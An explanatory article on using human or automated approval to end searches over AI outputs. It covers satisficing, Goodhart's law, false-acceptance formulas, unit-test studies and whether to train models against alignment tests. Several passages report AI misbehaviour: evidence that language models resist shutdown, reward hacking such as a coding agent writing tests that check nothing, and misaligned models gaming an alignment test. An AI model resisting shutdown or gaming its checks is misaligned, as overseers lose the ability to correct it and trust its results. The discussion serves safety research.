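# Human approval as a stopping rule for AI systems: how it ends a search and where it fails

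## What it means for human approval to end a search

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce one attempt after another until a person accepts one. An engineer may run an optimisation program until a design looks right, or an office worker may ask for redrafts of a letter until one is fit to send. Human approval then acts as a stopping rule, a condition that ends a search. People used such rules long before computers, but software has made each further attempt quick and easy, so searches can run much longer, and many systems now adjust to each refusal. These changes make it harder to know whether the accepted result is good or only seemed good to the person judging it. People who all stop at the first acceptable result from the same system may also end up with similar results.

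Suppose a bakery owner asks a language model (a program that writes text on request) for a slogan. The owner rejects eleven slogans, finds the twelfth acceptable, and stops asking. The language model is the *generator*, the source of the attempts. Other generators include evolutionary algorithms, which create new designs from old ones, and the training processes that produce AI models. Each slogan is a *candidate*, and the owner is the *judge*. The judge can also be an automatic test. The *approval stopping rule* is the owner's policy of ending the search after accepting a slogan.

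If the twelfth slogan already belongs to a rival bakery, the owner has made a *false acceptance*, which is a judge's approval of a bad candidate. How often this happens depends on the owner's care and on the *base rate*, the share of all the generator's candidates that are good. A short probability formula connects the two.

The result also depends on whether the generator responds to the verdicts. If the owner opens a fresh conversation for each request, every slogan comes from the same pool, and the twelfth is on average no better than the first. If the owner instead stays in one conversation and explains each refusal ("shorter, and no puns"), the model becomes an *adaptive generator*, changing what it writes in response. This helps as long as the owner's reactions reflect what makes a slogan good. When they don't, the same feedback leads the model towards slogans with flaws the owner doesn't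 notice.

### Three uses of the same "yes"

A search can also end after a fixed number of candidates, rather than when someone approves one. The owner could ask for twenty slogans at once and keep the favourite. *Best-of-n* automates this by drawing n candidates, scoring them all and returning the one with the highest score. The scores usually come from a *reward model*, which *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines as a function that takes a request and a response and returns a number, higher for preferable responses. Developers often train one on human judgements to predict how people would rate an output. A larger n raises the expected top score, but each extra candidate adds less than the one before.

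Approval can also train the generator. A company collects verdicts from many people and adjusts its model to make the approved kind of output more likely, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) distinguishes training, which changes the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour), from best-of-n and stopping rules, which leave the weights alone and take effort when the model is used.

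The damage a judge's mistakes do depends on how a system uses approval. When approval ends a search, a mistake produces one bad result. When approval picks from a set, the winner may have ranked first because it was good or because the judge overrated it, and a larger set makes a badly overrated winner more likely. When approval trains the generator, a mistake also affects later candidates, including those that other people will see. Real systems often combine these uses. For example, a developer trains a model on the approval of thousands of raters, and a user then stops at the model's first acceptable draft.

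Accepting a result is also different from halting a system in an emergency. The bakery owner who says yes has judged a slogan and can now use it, while an operator who cuts the power to a malfunctioning system has judged the process and usually gets no result. Approval fails as a stopping rule when the person says yes by mistake. An emergency stop fails when the operator notices trouble too late or the system keeps running. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth considers letting an AI system pursue an imperfect target until people notice that things are getting worse, and then switching it off. Neth points out that the last step requires a further assumption, that the system will not resist. There is some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though Neth thinks it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

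### Satisficing

*Satisficing* is economists' term for taking the first option that is good enough. Herbert Simon developed the theory as an alternative to the standard economic model of the 1950s, which assumed a chooser who knows the options, can work out the consequences of each and ranks all the outcomes on one scale. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he found a complete lack of evidence that people do such computations in choices of any complexity. In his much less demanding model, the chooser sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, with the *aspiration level* as the boundary, examines options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one.

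In Simon's example, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 would both be satisfactory, though any sensible seller would prefer the second. But Simon argued that the seller may never face that choice, because offers arrive in sequence and the seller must accept or reject each before seeing the next. A person asking a language model for slogans has an easier choice because they can look back at earlier slogans, but they still cannot compare the current one with those the model has yet to write.

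The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Simon valued this partly because it brings searches to an end, since repeated failure lowers the level until some option meets it. A persistent searcher may instead keep the level fixed and widen the range of options. After thirty dull slogans, the bakery owner has the same choice between settling for less and rewriting the request.

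In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) traced satisficing, or accepting a good enough option instead of searching for the best, to his 1955 paper and a companion from 1956. He said the theory showed how people could choose with reasonable amounts of calculation and very incomplete information, without "performing the impossible". In chess, for example, eight moves by each player allow roughly 10^24 legal variations. When Simon looked only for a clearly winning line in two middle-game positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in each. Even with faster computers, someone who wants to search for exactly as long as is worthwhile must know how much time and effort further search would take and what it would probably find. Simon's central claim was that people generally do not know this.

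Where they do know it, stopping at a threshold can be the best possible policy. Kalayci and colleagues treat repeated requests to a language model as a case of the Pandora's Box problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. Opening a box costs c and reveals a random reward v; the searcher can stop at any time and keep the best reward so far. If all the boxes share one known distribution of rewards, the optimal rule is to stop at the first reward that reaches a threshold τ, where τ satisfies

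E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c.

At the threshold τ, the average amount by which one more draw would beat τ equals the cost of drawing, c. A lower cost therefore justifies a stricter judge. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the condition becomes (1 − τ)²/2 = c, so a cost of 0.02 per draw gives a threshold of 0.8, and a cost of 0.005 raises it to 0.9.

A searcher who doesn't know the distribution has to estimate the threshold during the search. Simon's house seller does this by starting with a high price, watching the offers and adjusting. The algorithm of Kalayci and colleagues does something similar with reward-model scores, and it matched the scores of best-of-n with 15 to 35 per cent fewer candidates on average. Because these experiments used a reward model as the judge, they measure how many candidates a search needs to reach a given score, but they don't test whether the score is trustworthy.

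Whether satisficing is sensible or lazy depends on what the searcher can know. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) distinguish risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from uncertainty, where nobody can list the outcomes in advance. Their survey of six decades of research, *Satisficing*, finds that satisficing usually does worse than optimising under risk but can do better than complex strategies under uncertainty. The bakery owner faces both situations. A few hundred requests would reveal a good deal about the range of possible slogans, but almost nothing about how customers will respond to any of them.

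### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

A judge's approval is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what somebody actually wants. Proxies are useful because the real aim is often hard to measure, but they tend to become less reliable once people act on them. This is *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *Goodhart's Law*, an entry on the reasoning and AI forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a popular story in which Soviet planners graded a factory on the number of shoes it made. The factory turned out large numbers of tiny, useless ones.

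*Embedded Agency* follows a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who distinguish four ways in which this happens:

- **Regressional:** the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so selecting on one gives only some of the other. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get some tall, poor players.
- **Extremal:** hard selection leads to unusual cases where the old correlation no longer holds. A slogan that beats a hundred thousand others on catchiness may be too strange to print.
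- **Causal:** changing the proxy does not change the goal, because the two only shared a cause. Careful programmers write tests, but adding tests does not make careless code correct.
- **Adversarial:** somebody with different aims learns what the proxy rewards and supplies it.

Neth uses a simple model from Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell to show how the damage can happen. In the model, the value of a situation is x + y, where x might be happiness and y beauty, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y from exceeding 20. The best attainable situation has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If the proxy counts only happiness, maximising it pushes x to about 4.25 and y to zero, for a total of about 4.25. If x and y both started at 3, for a total of 6, the optimisation has made the situation worse. More generally, in this model, when resources are limited and the proxy omits some features,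 maximising the proxy completely drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level.

Using a proxy does not always end badly. In the same example, starting from 2 and 2, for a total of 4, maximising happiness leaves things slightly better than before. The theorem also concerns the long run and does not specify when the trouble starts. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes both good and bad outcomes. In its benign case, the proxy becomes uninformative under optimisation pressure, yet the goal still reaches its maximum, while in the strong case optimising the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. Which case applies depends on the particular proxy and goal, and has to be determined from evidence.

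*Reward hacking* is a form of Goodhart's law in which a machine that learns or searches scores well in a way its designers did not want. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software, that is told to maximise test coverage. The agent can write tests that run every line of the code but check none of its logic. When the score is a person's approval, reward hacking means winning that approval through the person's errors of judgement. This can happen without any intent to deceive. If confident prose wins approval more often than accurate prose, any process that favours approved outputs will favour confident prose.

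### The case for stopping on approval

People can often recognise what they cannot specify. The bakery owner cannot write down the conditions for a good slogan but can reject a bad one in a second. Simon noted that people may not know how well they like cheese until they have eaten some, and seeing real candidates during a search lets preferences form in the same way. The judge also only has to say yes or no, whereas an optimiser would need a written ranking of every possible slogan and a rule for trading wit against clarity before it began.

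A second argument follows from Goodhart's law. Optimising a faulty proxy harder tends to do more harm, and a search that stops at "good enough" optimises less hard than one that runs to the maximum. In Neth's example, happiness and beauty both start at 3, which leaves some resources unused. Happiness can rise to about 3.58 before beauty has to fall, and stopping there yields a total of 6.58, above both the starting total of 6 and the maximiser's 4.25. *Principled Satisficing To Avoid Goodhart* (2024), a forum essay, recommends satisficing for this reason but concedes that it has no answer for a system with unlimited power to optimise. The protection also depends on a moderate bar, because a judge who accepts only one candidate in a million selects about as severely as a maximiser does.

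Finally, approval makes a person responsible for the result. Someone looked at the slogan, could have refused it and can explain the choice to others. This has some value when the result affects people who had no part in the search, even if an automatic score would have picked equally well. The argument is weaker when the judge lacks the time or knowledge to inspect what they are accepting, because they are then responsible in name only for a result they could not properly assess.

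### The case against

Judges get tired and make mistakes, and a long search gives them many chances to err. Simon's falling aspiration level guarantees that a search will end, but this is also a problem, because if each refusal lowers the judge's standard a little, a long enough search will end in approval whether or not the candidates improve. Someone who sees only the approval can't tell whether the fiftieth candidate was excellent or the judge was exhausted.

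The generator's influence on the judge is a separate problem from fatigue. A judge with fixed standards can at least make consistent mistakes that people can measure. An adaptive generator may learn which mistakes the judge makes, or present its candidates in a way that shifts the judge's standards. The argument that stopping at approval reduces pressure on the proxy is much weaker here, because that pressure may have built up during training or over many rounds of feedback, before the judge saw the candidate that ended the search.

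Even an alert and independent judge may be unable to see what matters. Neth proposes to deal with faulty proxies by stopping once things get worse, but concedes that people often cannot tell when that has happened. Some of what they value is hard to measure, effects arrive late, and something else may have caused the decline. A judge asked to approve a candidate has the same difficulty and less evidence, because the judge usually decides before the candidate has had any effects.

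Stopping at the first acceptable result can also mean missing a better one. People base their aspiration level on experience, so someone who has seen only mediocre slogans will set it low. Setting it well requires some idea of what the generator could produce, which is the knowledge that satisficing lets people do without. A judge can gain part of that knowledge by looking at a batch of candidates before setting the level, which is easy with a language model. This is much harder when each candidate is a trained model or a finished building, and the first acceptable one may then be the only one anybody examines.

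## Drawing answers until one is accepted

In the simplest search, the generator produces each candidate independently, without feedback from the judge, as when the bakery owner starts a new conversation for each slogan. A short calculation then gives the chance that the accepted slogan is good and how many slogans the owner can expect to read.

### The acceptance formula

The calculation depends on the base rate p and two probabilities that describe the judge. The *true acceptance rate* T is the probability that the judge accepts a good candidate, and the *false acceptance rate* F is the probability that the judge accepts a bad one. A perfect judge has T = 1 and F = 0, while a judge who decides by tossing a coin has T = F = 0.5.

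A draw produces a good candidate that the judge accepts with probability pT, and a bad candidate that the judge accepts with probability (1 − p)F. The sum of the two is the probability that the search ends on that draw. Dividing the first by the sum gives the chance that an accepted candidate is good:

P(good | accepted) = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

The same sum determines the length of the search. If every draw has the same chance of ending it, the average number of draws is one divided by that chance, just as a die takes six throws on average to show a six:

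expected draws = 1 / (pT + (1 − p)F).

Suppose one slogan in five is good (p = 0.2), and the owner accepts 90 per cent of good slogans and 5 per cent of bad ones. Out of 1,000 slogans, the owner would accept 180 of the 200 good ones and 40 of the 800 bad ones. So 180 of the 220 accepted slogans, or 82 per cent, would be good, and the search takes about 4.5 draws on average.

Now suppose the owner becomes careless and accepts 30 per cent of bad slogans. The 800 bad slogans yield 240 acceptances instead of 40, so only 43 per cent of accepted slogans are good. The search also shortens to about 2.4 draws. A software company that tracked only how quickly customers accept a result would record this as an improvement.

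Writing the formula as odds makes it easier to see which errors matter. The odds that an accepted candidate is good are the odds before judging, p/(1 − p), multiplied by T/F. For the slogans, the odds before judging are 1 to 4. The careful owner multiplies them by 18 and the careless one by 3. Raising the careful owner's T from 0.9 to 1 would increase the chance that the accepted slogan is good only from 82 to 83 per cent, whereas halving F would increase it to 90 per cent. Rejecting a good slogan mostly just delays the search, because another will come along. A stricter owner who accepted only 45 per cent of good slogans but just 1 per cent of bad ones would choose a good slogan 92 per cent of the time, after about ten draws on average.

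When good candidates are rare, even a very accurate judge accepts many bad ones. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) applies the formula to automated searches for security flaws. In its example, 1 per cent of candidates are good (p = 0.01), and the judge accepts 90 per cent of the good candidates (T = 0.9) and 1 per cent of the bad ones (F = 0.01). Only 48 per cent of the accepted candidates are good. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that if the judge accepts every good candidate and F stays fixed, a weaker generator always produces a larger share of false acceptances.

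The formula does not include the number of earlier rejections, so as long as p, T and F stay the same, a slogan accepted on the fiftieth draw is as likely to be good as one accepted on the first. Drawing more candidates only raises the chance that one is accepted. For a searcher who gives up after N draws, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) multiplies the chance that the judge accepts anything within N draws by the chance that an accepted candidate is good. The careful bakery owner finishes with a good slogan 58 per cent of the time if the limit is five draws and 75 per cent if it is ten. No limit raises this above 82 per cent.

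Drawing more answers does harm when the pool contains no good ones. Any acceptance is then false, and each further draw adds to the chance of accepting a bad answer. With F = 0.05, ten draws give a 1 − 0.95^10 = 40 per cent chance of a false acceptance. With F = 0.3, the chance is 97 per cent. Requests with no good answer in the pool are common in practice. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, gets 27 per cent of its attempts right on a set of 128 competition mathematics problems. Ten attempts include a correct one 61 per cent of the time, compared with the 96 per cent expected if all the problems were equally hard, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

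### Unit tests as the judge

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how much false acceptances matter when language models write programs. Their paper, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It responded to a hope that cheap, weak models could match expensive ones by trying again until their work passed a check. In these experiments, the check was a set of *unit tests*, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers.

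The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. Each exercise has a few original tests, and extended versions of the collections, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more. Stroebl and colleagues accepted a program if it passed the original tests, and counted the acceptance as false if the program failed the extended tests. In one exercise, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also cut off everything after the decimal point, and it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

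For most models, the researchers collected at least 200 programs per exercise on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o, the most accurate in the study. They assumed that any program passing the extended tests was correct. If some of those programs were wrong, the true number of false acceptances is higher than the researchers reported.

With unlimited attempts, a search continues until some program passes, so its accuracy equals the share of passing programs that are correct. This share is the ceiling in the acceptance formula. Stroebl and colleagues found that the ceiling fell almost linearly as models got weaker. For several models it was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of retries could have closed the gap. Most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests, but these were common. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ exercises, more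 than a tenth of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

The researchers suspected that weaker models understand the exercises less well and therefore write fragile programs that pass only because the tests have gaps. The acceptance formula offers a simpler explanation, since a model that is rarely right has a low p, which leads to many false acceptances even if the judge treats every model alike. Iyengar's reanalysis of the same data supports this simpler explanation. Stronger models make far fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to catch. Averaged over exercises, only 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, one of the weaker models, passed the original HumanEval tests, compared with 31 per cent of GPT-4o's.

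The two papers seem to contradict each other because they use "false positive rate" for different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues mean the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar means F, the share of wrong programs that the judge accepts. Both findings can be true. Suppose a weak model is right 10 per cent of the time with F = 0.015, and a strong one is right 90 per cent of the time with F = 0.31. If the tests pass every correct program, about 12 per cent of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3 per cent of the strong model's.

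Iyengar's result implies that when someone upgrades a generator but keeps the judge, the old estimate of F no longer applies and the new F is probably higher. Adjusting the pass mark can correct for this if the judge gives scores, but a pass-or-fail test has no mark to adjust. Under 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a larger Llama model passed a fixed mark more often than wrong answers from a smaller one, but the difference disappeared once Iyengar reset the mark for each generator.

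### How many attempts are worth making

A wrong program that goes into use can do more harm than a correct one does good. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each search a reward of 1 if it accepted a correct program, 0 if it gave up, and a penalty if it accepted a wrong one. They tried penalties of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and subtracted nothing for attempts. For each model, they shuffled 200 programs per exercise a thousand times and calculated the average reward for every possible limit on attempts.

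Even when attempts themselves carried no penalty, the best limit on their number was often below ten. With a penalty of 4 for accepting a wrong program, it was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models compared. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero, because the expected harm from a false acceptance outweighed the benefit of a correct program even on the first attempt.

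Under the acceptance formula, a late acceptance is as trustworthy as an early one for any single exercise, but these searches covered a mixture of easy and hard exercises. A model solves an easy exercise within a few attempts, so the searches still running after several rejections are mostly on hard ones, where p is low. An answer accepted after a long search is therefore more likely to be wrong, even when the judge is as careful as ever.

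Stroebl and colleagues model this with two levels of difficulty, using values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Of the exercises, 58 per cent are easy, with p = 0.87, and the rest are hard, with p = 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program accepted on the first attempt is correct 84 per cent of the time. One rejection raises the probability that the exercise is hard from 42 to 83 per cent, so a program accepted on the second attempt is correct only 58 per cent of the time. This falls to 42 per cent on the third attempt and eventually settles near 37.

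If a false acceptance does c times as much harm as a correct program does good, another attempt is worth making only while the chance that an accepted program is correct exceeds c/(1 + c). For c = 1 the threshold is 50 per cent, so the searcher should stop after two attempts. For c = 2 it is 67 per cent, which allows one attempt. For c = 10 it is 91 per cent, so the model isn't worth using at all.

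These exact limits shouldn't be applied to other settings, because the generators date from 2024 or earlier, the exercises are short, and the right penalty depends on what the program is for. Stroebl and colleagues also found that false acceptances rose steeply with the number of attempts for some models, such as Llama 3.1 70B. They rose much more slowly for the Code Llama models, so longer searches with those models were worthwhile when the penalty was low. The researchers could not explain the difference. The general lesson is to set a limit before starting and to treat a long run of rejections as a reason to doubt the next acceptance.

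### From unit tests to human judges

Unit tests normally give the same result for the same program, and in these experiments they had no false rejections. People, however, reject good candidates, change their minds and can tire during a long search. The ceiling still applies to human judges, because it requires only that the judge sometimes accepts a bad candidate. The warning about long searches also applies, because it depends on the mixture of easy and hard requests. Using human judges changes the size and stability of T and F.

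Some measurements suggest that F can be high for human judges. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the assessments. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct assessments. Counting everything they did not object to as accepted gives a T of 0.9 and an F of 0.56. With such a judge, the quality of accepted results depends mostly on the generator. If the generator is right 80 per cent of the time, approval raises the chance of a good result only to 87 per cent, and if it is right 20 per cent of the time, approval raises the chance to 29 per cent.

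A person's F also depends on which candidates they are shown. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained people pairs of passport-style photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Most of the pairs were of different people whom commercial face recognition software had scored as similar. Reviewers accepted 67 per cent of the true matches. They wrongly accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches the software would make at a lenient setting, and 21 per cent of those it would still make at a much stricter one. At the strict setting, reviewers' errors varied nearly twofold between four software products of similar accuracy.

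The strict setting had removed the easy mistakes and left the lookalikes. This could happen with any generator that screens its output before a person sees it. A company that measured its reviewers on unscreened candidates would overestimate how many errors they catch in screened ones. Screening can still be worthwhile. In the face recognition study, the strict setting let through about a hundredth as many false matches as the lenient one, a reduction that far outweighs a two- or threefold rise in F. Edakoth and colleagues also note that nine of the twelve pairs each person saw were of different people, which may have made reviewers more inclined to answer "different" than they would be at work.

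Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes, but a majority vote makes things slightly worse when most of them accept the same bad candidate. Iyengar shows that a vote lowers the ceiling whenever it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Replacing one verdict with the majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised T from 0.931 to 0.955 but also raised F from 0.507 to 0.534, and barely changed the final success rate. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less. There, the majority of nine verdicts cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised success by up to 4.8 percentage points.

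The eight judges in that experiment were language models, and a committee of people might overlap less or more. Colleagues with the same training who read the same persuasive draft could easily make the same mistake. A second reviewer therefore helps most when they check something the first one did not, such as the readability of code. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed the original tests but were wrong also tended to be less readable, for instance because they ignored requested naming conventions. A person reading the code might notice this, but a test that only runs the code would not reveal it.

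### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Many judges, such as a reward model or a person who marks slogans out of ten, can score how good a candidate seems as well as accept or reject it. The searcher then chooses a threshold and accepts the first candidate whose score reaches it. Raising the threshold lowers F, but it also lowers T, because some good candidates score below it.

A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, a term from signal detection theory, shows this trade-off. It plots F on the horizontal axis and T on the vertical axis, with one point for each threshold. A threshold low enough to pass every candidate gives the top right corner, where both rates are 1. As the threshold rises, the point moves down and to the left, reaching the bottom left corner when nothing passes. If a judge's scores are unrelated to quality, good and bad candidates pass equally often, and the curve is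 a straight diagonal. A useful judge's curve bows above that diagonal.

The acceptance formula applies at every point on the curve. The odds that an accepted candidate is good depend on T/F, the slope of a straight line from the bottom left corner to that point. If the curve is *concave*, meaning that it flattens steadily as F grows, this line gets steeper as the threshold rises. A stricter threshold then always makes an accepted candidate more likely to be good, but it requires more draws.

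*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) uses the ROC curve to compare this kind of search with best-of-n. It proves that for a single question, the base rate and the ROC curve completely determine the accuracy of both methods. If the curve is concave, accepting the first candidate above a suitable threshold is at least as accurate as best-of-n with the same average number of draws.

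A hypothetical judge shows the size of the effect. Suppose p is 0.2 and the judge's curve is T = 16F/(1 + 15F), which has the usual bowed shape. The table gives the threshold for each average number of draws and the resulting share of good final answers.

| Average draws | F at the threshold | T at the threshold | Good answers, threshold | Good answers, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
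| 2 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 37% | 32% |
| 8 | 0.047 | 0.44 | 70% | 60% |
| 32 | 0.009 | 0.12 | 78% | 76% |
| No limit | approaches 0 | approaches 0 | 80% | 80% |

The search with a threshold does better in the middle rows because it draws only as many candidates as it needs. Best-of-8 draws eight candidates even if the first is excellent, and it returns the best of the eight even if all of them are poor. A search with a threshold stops at once in the first case and continues in the second. Kalayci and colleagues found that their adaptive method's saving over best-of-n grew as the target became stricter. When a judge can only say yes or no, drawing more candidates after the first acceptance has no benefit. In Iyengar's simulations with programming problems, stopping at the first acceptance achieved about the same success as using the whole budget and cost 5 to 25 per cent less.

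Best-of-n still has practical advantages. A computer can generate all n candidates at the same time, and the amount of computation is known beforehand. A search with a threshold has to wait for each verdict, and with bad luck it can run for a long time. If the searcher has only a few attempts, a strict threshold can also reduce the number of problems solved. In an example from Iyengar, an AI judge screened repairs to real software. With a single attempt and a threshold of 0.5, the share of problems solved fell from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent, because the judge rejected correct repairs and there was no second attempt. Strict thresholds became worthwhile from about four attempts.

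### Why both methods reach the same limit

The last row of the table is the same for both methods because a very long search selects only candidates with the highest scores, whether it uses an extremely strict threshold or picks the top scorer from an enormous number. The proportion of good candidates among them depends on the slope of the ROC curve at its bottom left corner. In the invented example, the odds that a candidate is good are 1 to 4 before judging. The slope is 16, and multiplying the odds by it gives 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

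Dorner and colleagues also cover the case in which some good candidates score higher than every bad one. The curve then starts above the corner, and the limit is 100 per cent. A coarse scale makes this less likely. If a person marks slogans out of ten and gives some bad ones a ten, the limit is the share of good slogans among the tens, however many the person reads.

More draws can also make results worse if the judge's curve isn't concave. This happens when the judge gives its highest scores to an unusual kind of bad candidate, such as a polished forgery, so that raising the threshold removes good candidates faster than bad ones. This is a precise version of extremal Goodhart. Dorner and colleagues proved that when answers are either right or wrong, best-of-n can lose accuracy with more draws only if the curve isn't concave.

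The same limit may apply to some forms of training. Dorner and colleagues considered a developer who trains a generator to win a judge's approval while steadily weakening the penalty for departing from the original model. They showed that the ideal result produces the same distribution of answers as drawing from the original model until the judge accepts one. In that idealised case, training makes acceptable answers easier to obtain but doesn't change the proportion of false acceptances.

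### Why short trials do not predict long searches

Dorner and colleagues proved that a developer who sees accuracy rise over a few draws can't safely conclude that it will keep rising with more. Short searches use lenient thresholds, which belong to the upper right part of the ROC curve, while long searches depend on the lower left, and the shape of one part is a poor guide to the shape of the other. Any accuracy figures up to a given budget exactly fit some judges that end up always right with more draws and others that end up always wrong. If the curve is assumed to be concave, accuracy can't decline, but the developer still can't tell whether it will stop improving or eventually reach 100 per cent.

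Their experiments used open language models from the Qwen3 and Llama families as generators and judges on school and competition mathematics. They drew 1,000 answers to each of a small set of questions, and their formulas closely predicted the accuracy of both methods. On one question, several judges gave nearly identical best-of-n results up to three draws and then diverged. Across a whole test set of school problems, a judge eight times the size of a small one did better only in longer searches, so a quick trial would not have revealed its advantage. The proofs cover only one question at a time, but thresholds also beat best-of-n across both full test sets when there were few draws. The gap closed as the number of draws grew.

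Measuring the judge directly predicts success more reliably than extending a trend from early results, at least when the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts. Iyengar estimated p, T and F from 32 labelled answers per problem and used them to predict success in searches of up to 8,192 draws with a simulated judge. The predictions were off by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.6 for a curve fitted to the early results, which kept predicting growth after progress had stopped. With real programming tests as the judge, the advantage shrank to 0.6 points. For searches that returned the highest-scoring software repair, Iyengar's method did worse than the fitted curve, with errors of 3.3 points against 1.6. Its predictions for those searches depended heavily on the few highest-scoring candidates, which a small sample seldom contains.

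## Retraining a model until it passes an alignment test

The acceptance formula assumes that a judge's verdicts don't affect later candidates. When a company tests AI models for *alignment*, which means roughly that a model pursues what its developers intend, each candidate is a whole trained model. Whether the assumption holds depends on how the company uses the test. It can run the test only after training and discard any model that fails, or it can build the test into training, so that the model changes until it passes.

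### Discarding failures or training against the test

In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott compared the two uses in a thought experiment, summarised in the 2026 forum post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* A developer has a list of training ideas, 10 per cent of which produce an aligned model, and a test that 90 per cent of aligned models pass and 90 per cent of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to game, because a tiny change to the weights of a misaligned model that fails would make it pass but leave it misaligned.

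Suppose the developer picks an idea at random, trains a model, tests it once at the end, and starts again with another idea if it fails. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be aligned and 900 misaligned. 90 aligned models and 90 misaligned ones would pass the test, so an accepted model has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. The search takes between five and six training runs on average.

Suppose the developer instead penalises the model during training whenever it fails the test. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the penalty, and the shortest way for a misaligned model to pass is a tiny change that lets it game the test. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10 per cent. MacDermott regards this figure as probable because it depends on the path training takes, whereas the 50 per cent figure follows mathematically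 from the assumptions.

He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops passers-by and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed almost certainly speaks French. Bob announces the sentence and the prize on a poster. The first person to read it can look up the translation before reaching him, so his winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else in the street.

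In the acceptance formula, discarding models that fail leaves the true acceptance rate at 0.9 and the false acceptance rate at 0.1, while training against the test pushes both towards 1. Even if partial gaming raised the false acceptance rate to just 0.5, only 17 per cent of accepted models would be aligned.

The 50 per cent figure holds only if every training run is an independent draw from the same list. That means one idea's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail, and the developer doesn't use earlier verdicts to choose or adjust the next idea. Real developers would find both conditions hard to meet.

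### Weak tests, shared failures and small budgets

Discarding models that fail achieves little when aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1 per cent of models are aligned, and these are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of being aligned. MacDermott accepts this, but adds that several decent tests could together be as good as one excellent test if their errors were independent. If a developer had five such independent tests, each passing 90 per cent of aligned models and 45 per cent of misaligned ones, a model that passed all five would have about a 24 per cent chance of being aligned. On average, the developer would need about 41 training runs to get a model that passed all five.

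Another objection is that the ideas probably succeed or fail together. The same community of researchers produced them, often from the same assumptions, and alignment may just be easy or hard. In the extreme case, there is a 10 per cent chance that every idea on the list works and a 90 per cent chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt is still aligned 50 per cent of the time. But one failure is strong evidence that nothing on the list works, so a model that passes on the second attempt is aligned only 10 per cent of the time, and on the third about 1 per cent. A developer who keeps going until something passes ends up with an aligned model 10 per cent of the time, as if there had been no test. In a milder case, where the list is equally likely to contain 20 per cent good ideas or none, the developer ends up with an aligned model 35 per cent of the time. MacDermott agrees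 that his argument matters only if some ideas work and others don't.

Training runs are also expensive. In a hypothetical case from one reply to MacDermott, each run costs $10 billion and the organisation will discard only a few before giving up on the method. With MacDermott's numbers and a limit of three runs, there is a 55 per cent chance that no model passes. The developer must then either release nothing or break the stopping rule by releasing a model that failed, which would have only about a 1 per cent chance of being aligned.

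### Developers who learn from each failure

After an expensive model fails the test, the developer asks why and changes something before trying again. The developer and the training process together then form an adaptive generator, because the results of a test meant to end the search now also influence what is tried next. MacDermott concedes that ordinary machine learning works this way, with earlier test scores guiding later attempts, but thinks this distorts a test far less than training on it directly.

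Statisticians have a theory of how quickly such a test becomes unreliable with reuse. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies the *holdout set*, a portion of data that analysts keep back to check their conclusions. The check is fair the first time, but if an analyst uses the result to choose the next analysis, later conclusions can fit chance patterns in the holdout set. Dwork and colleagues list stopping conditions and decisions by a human analyst among the ways this happens.

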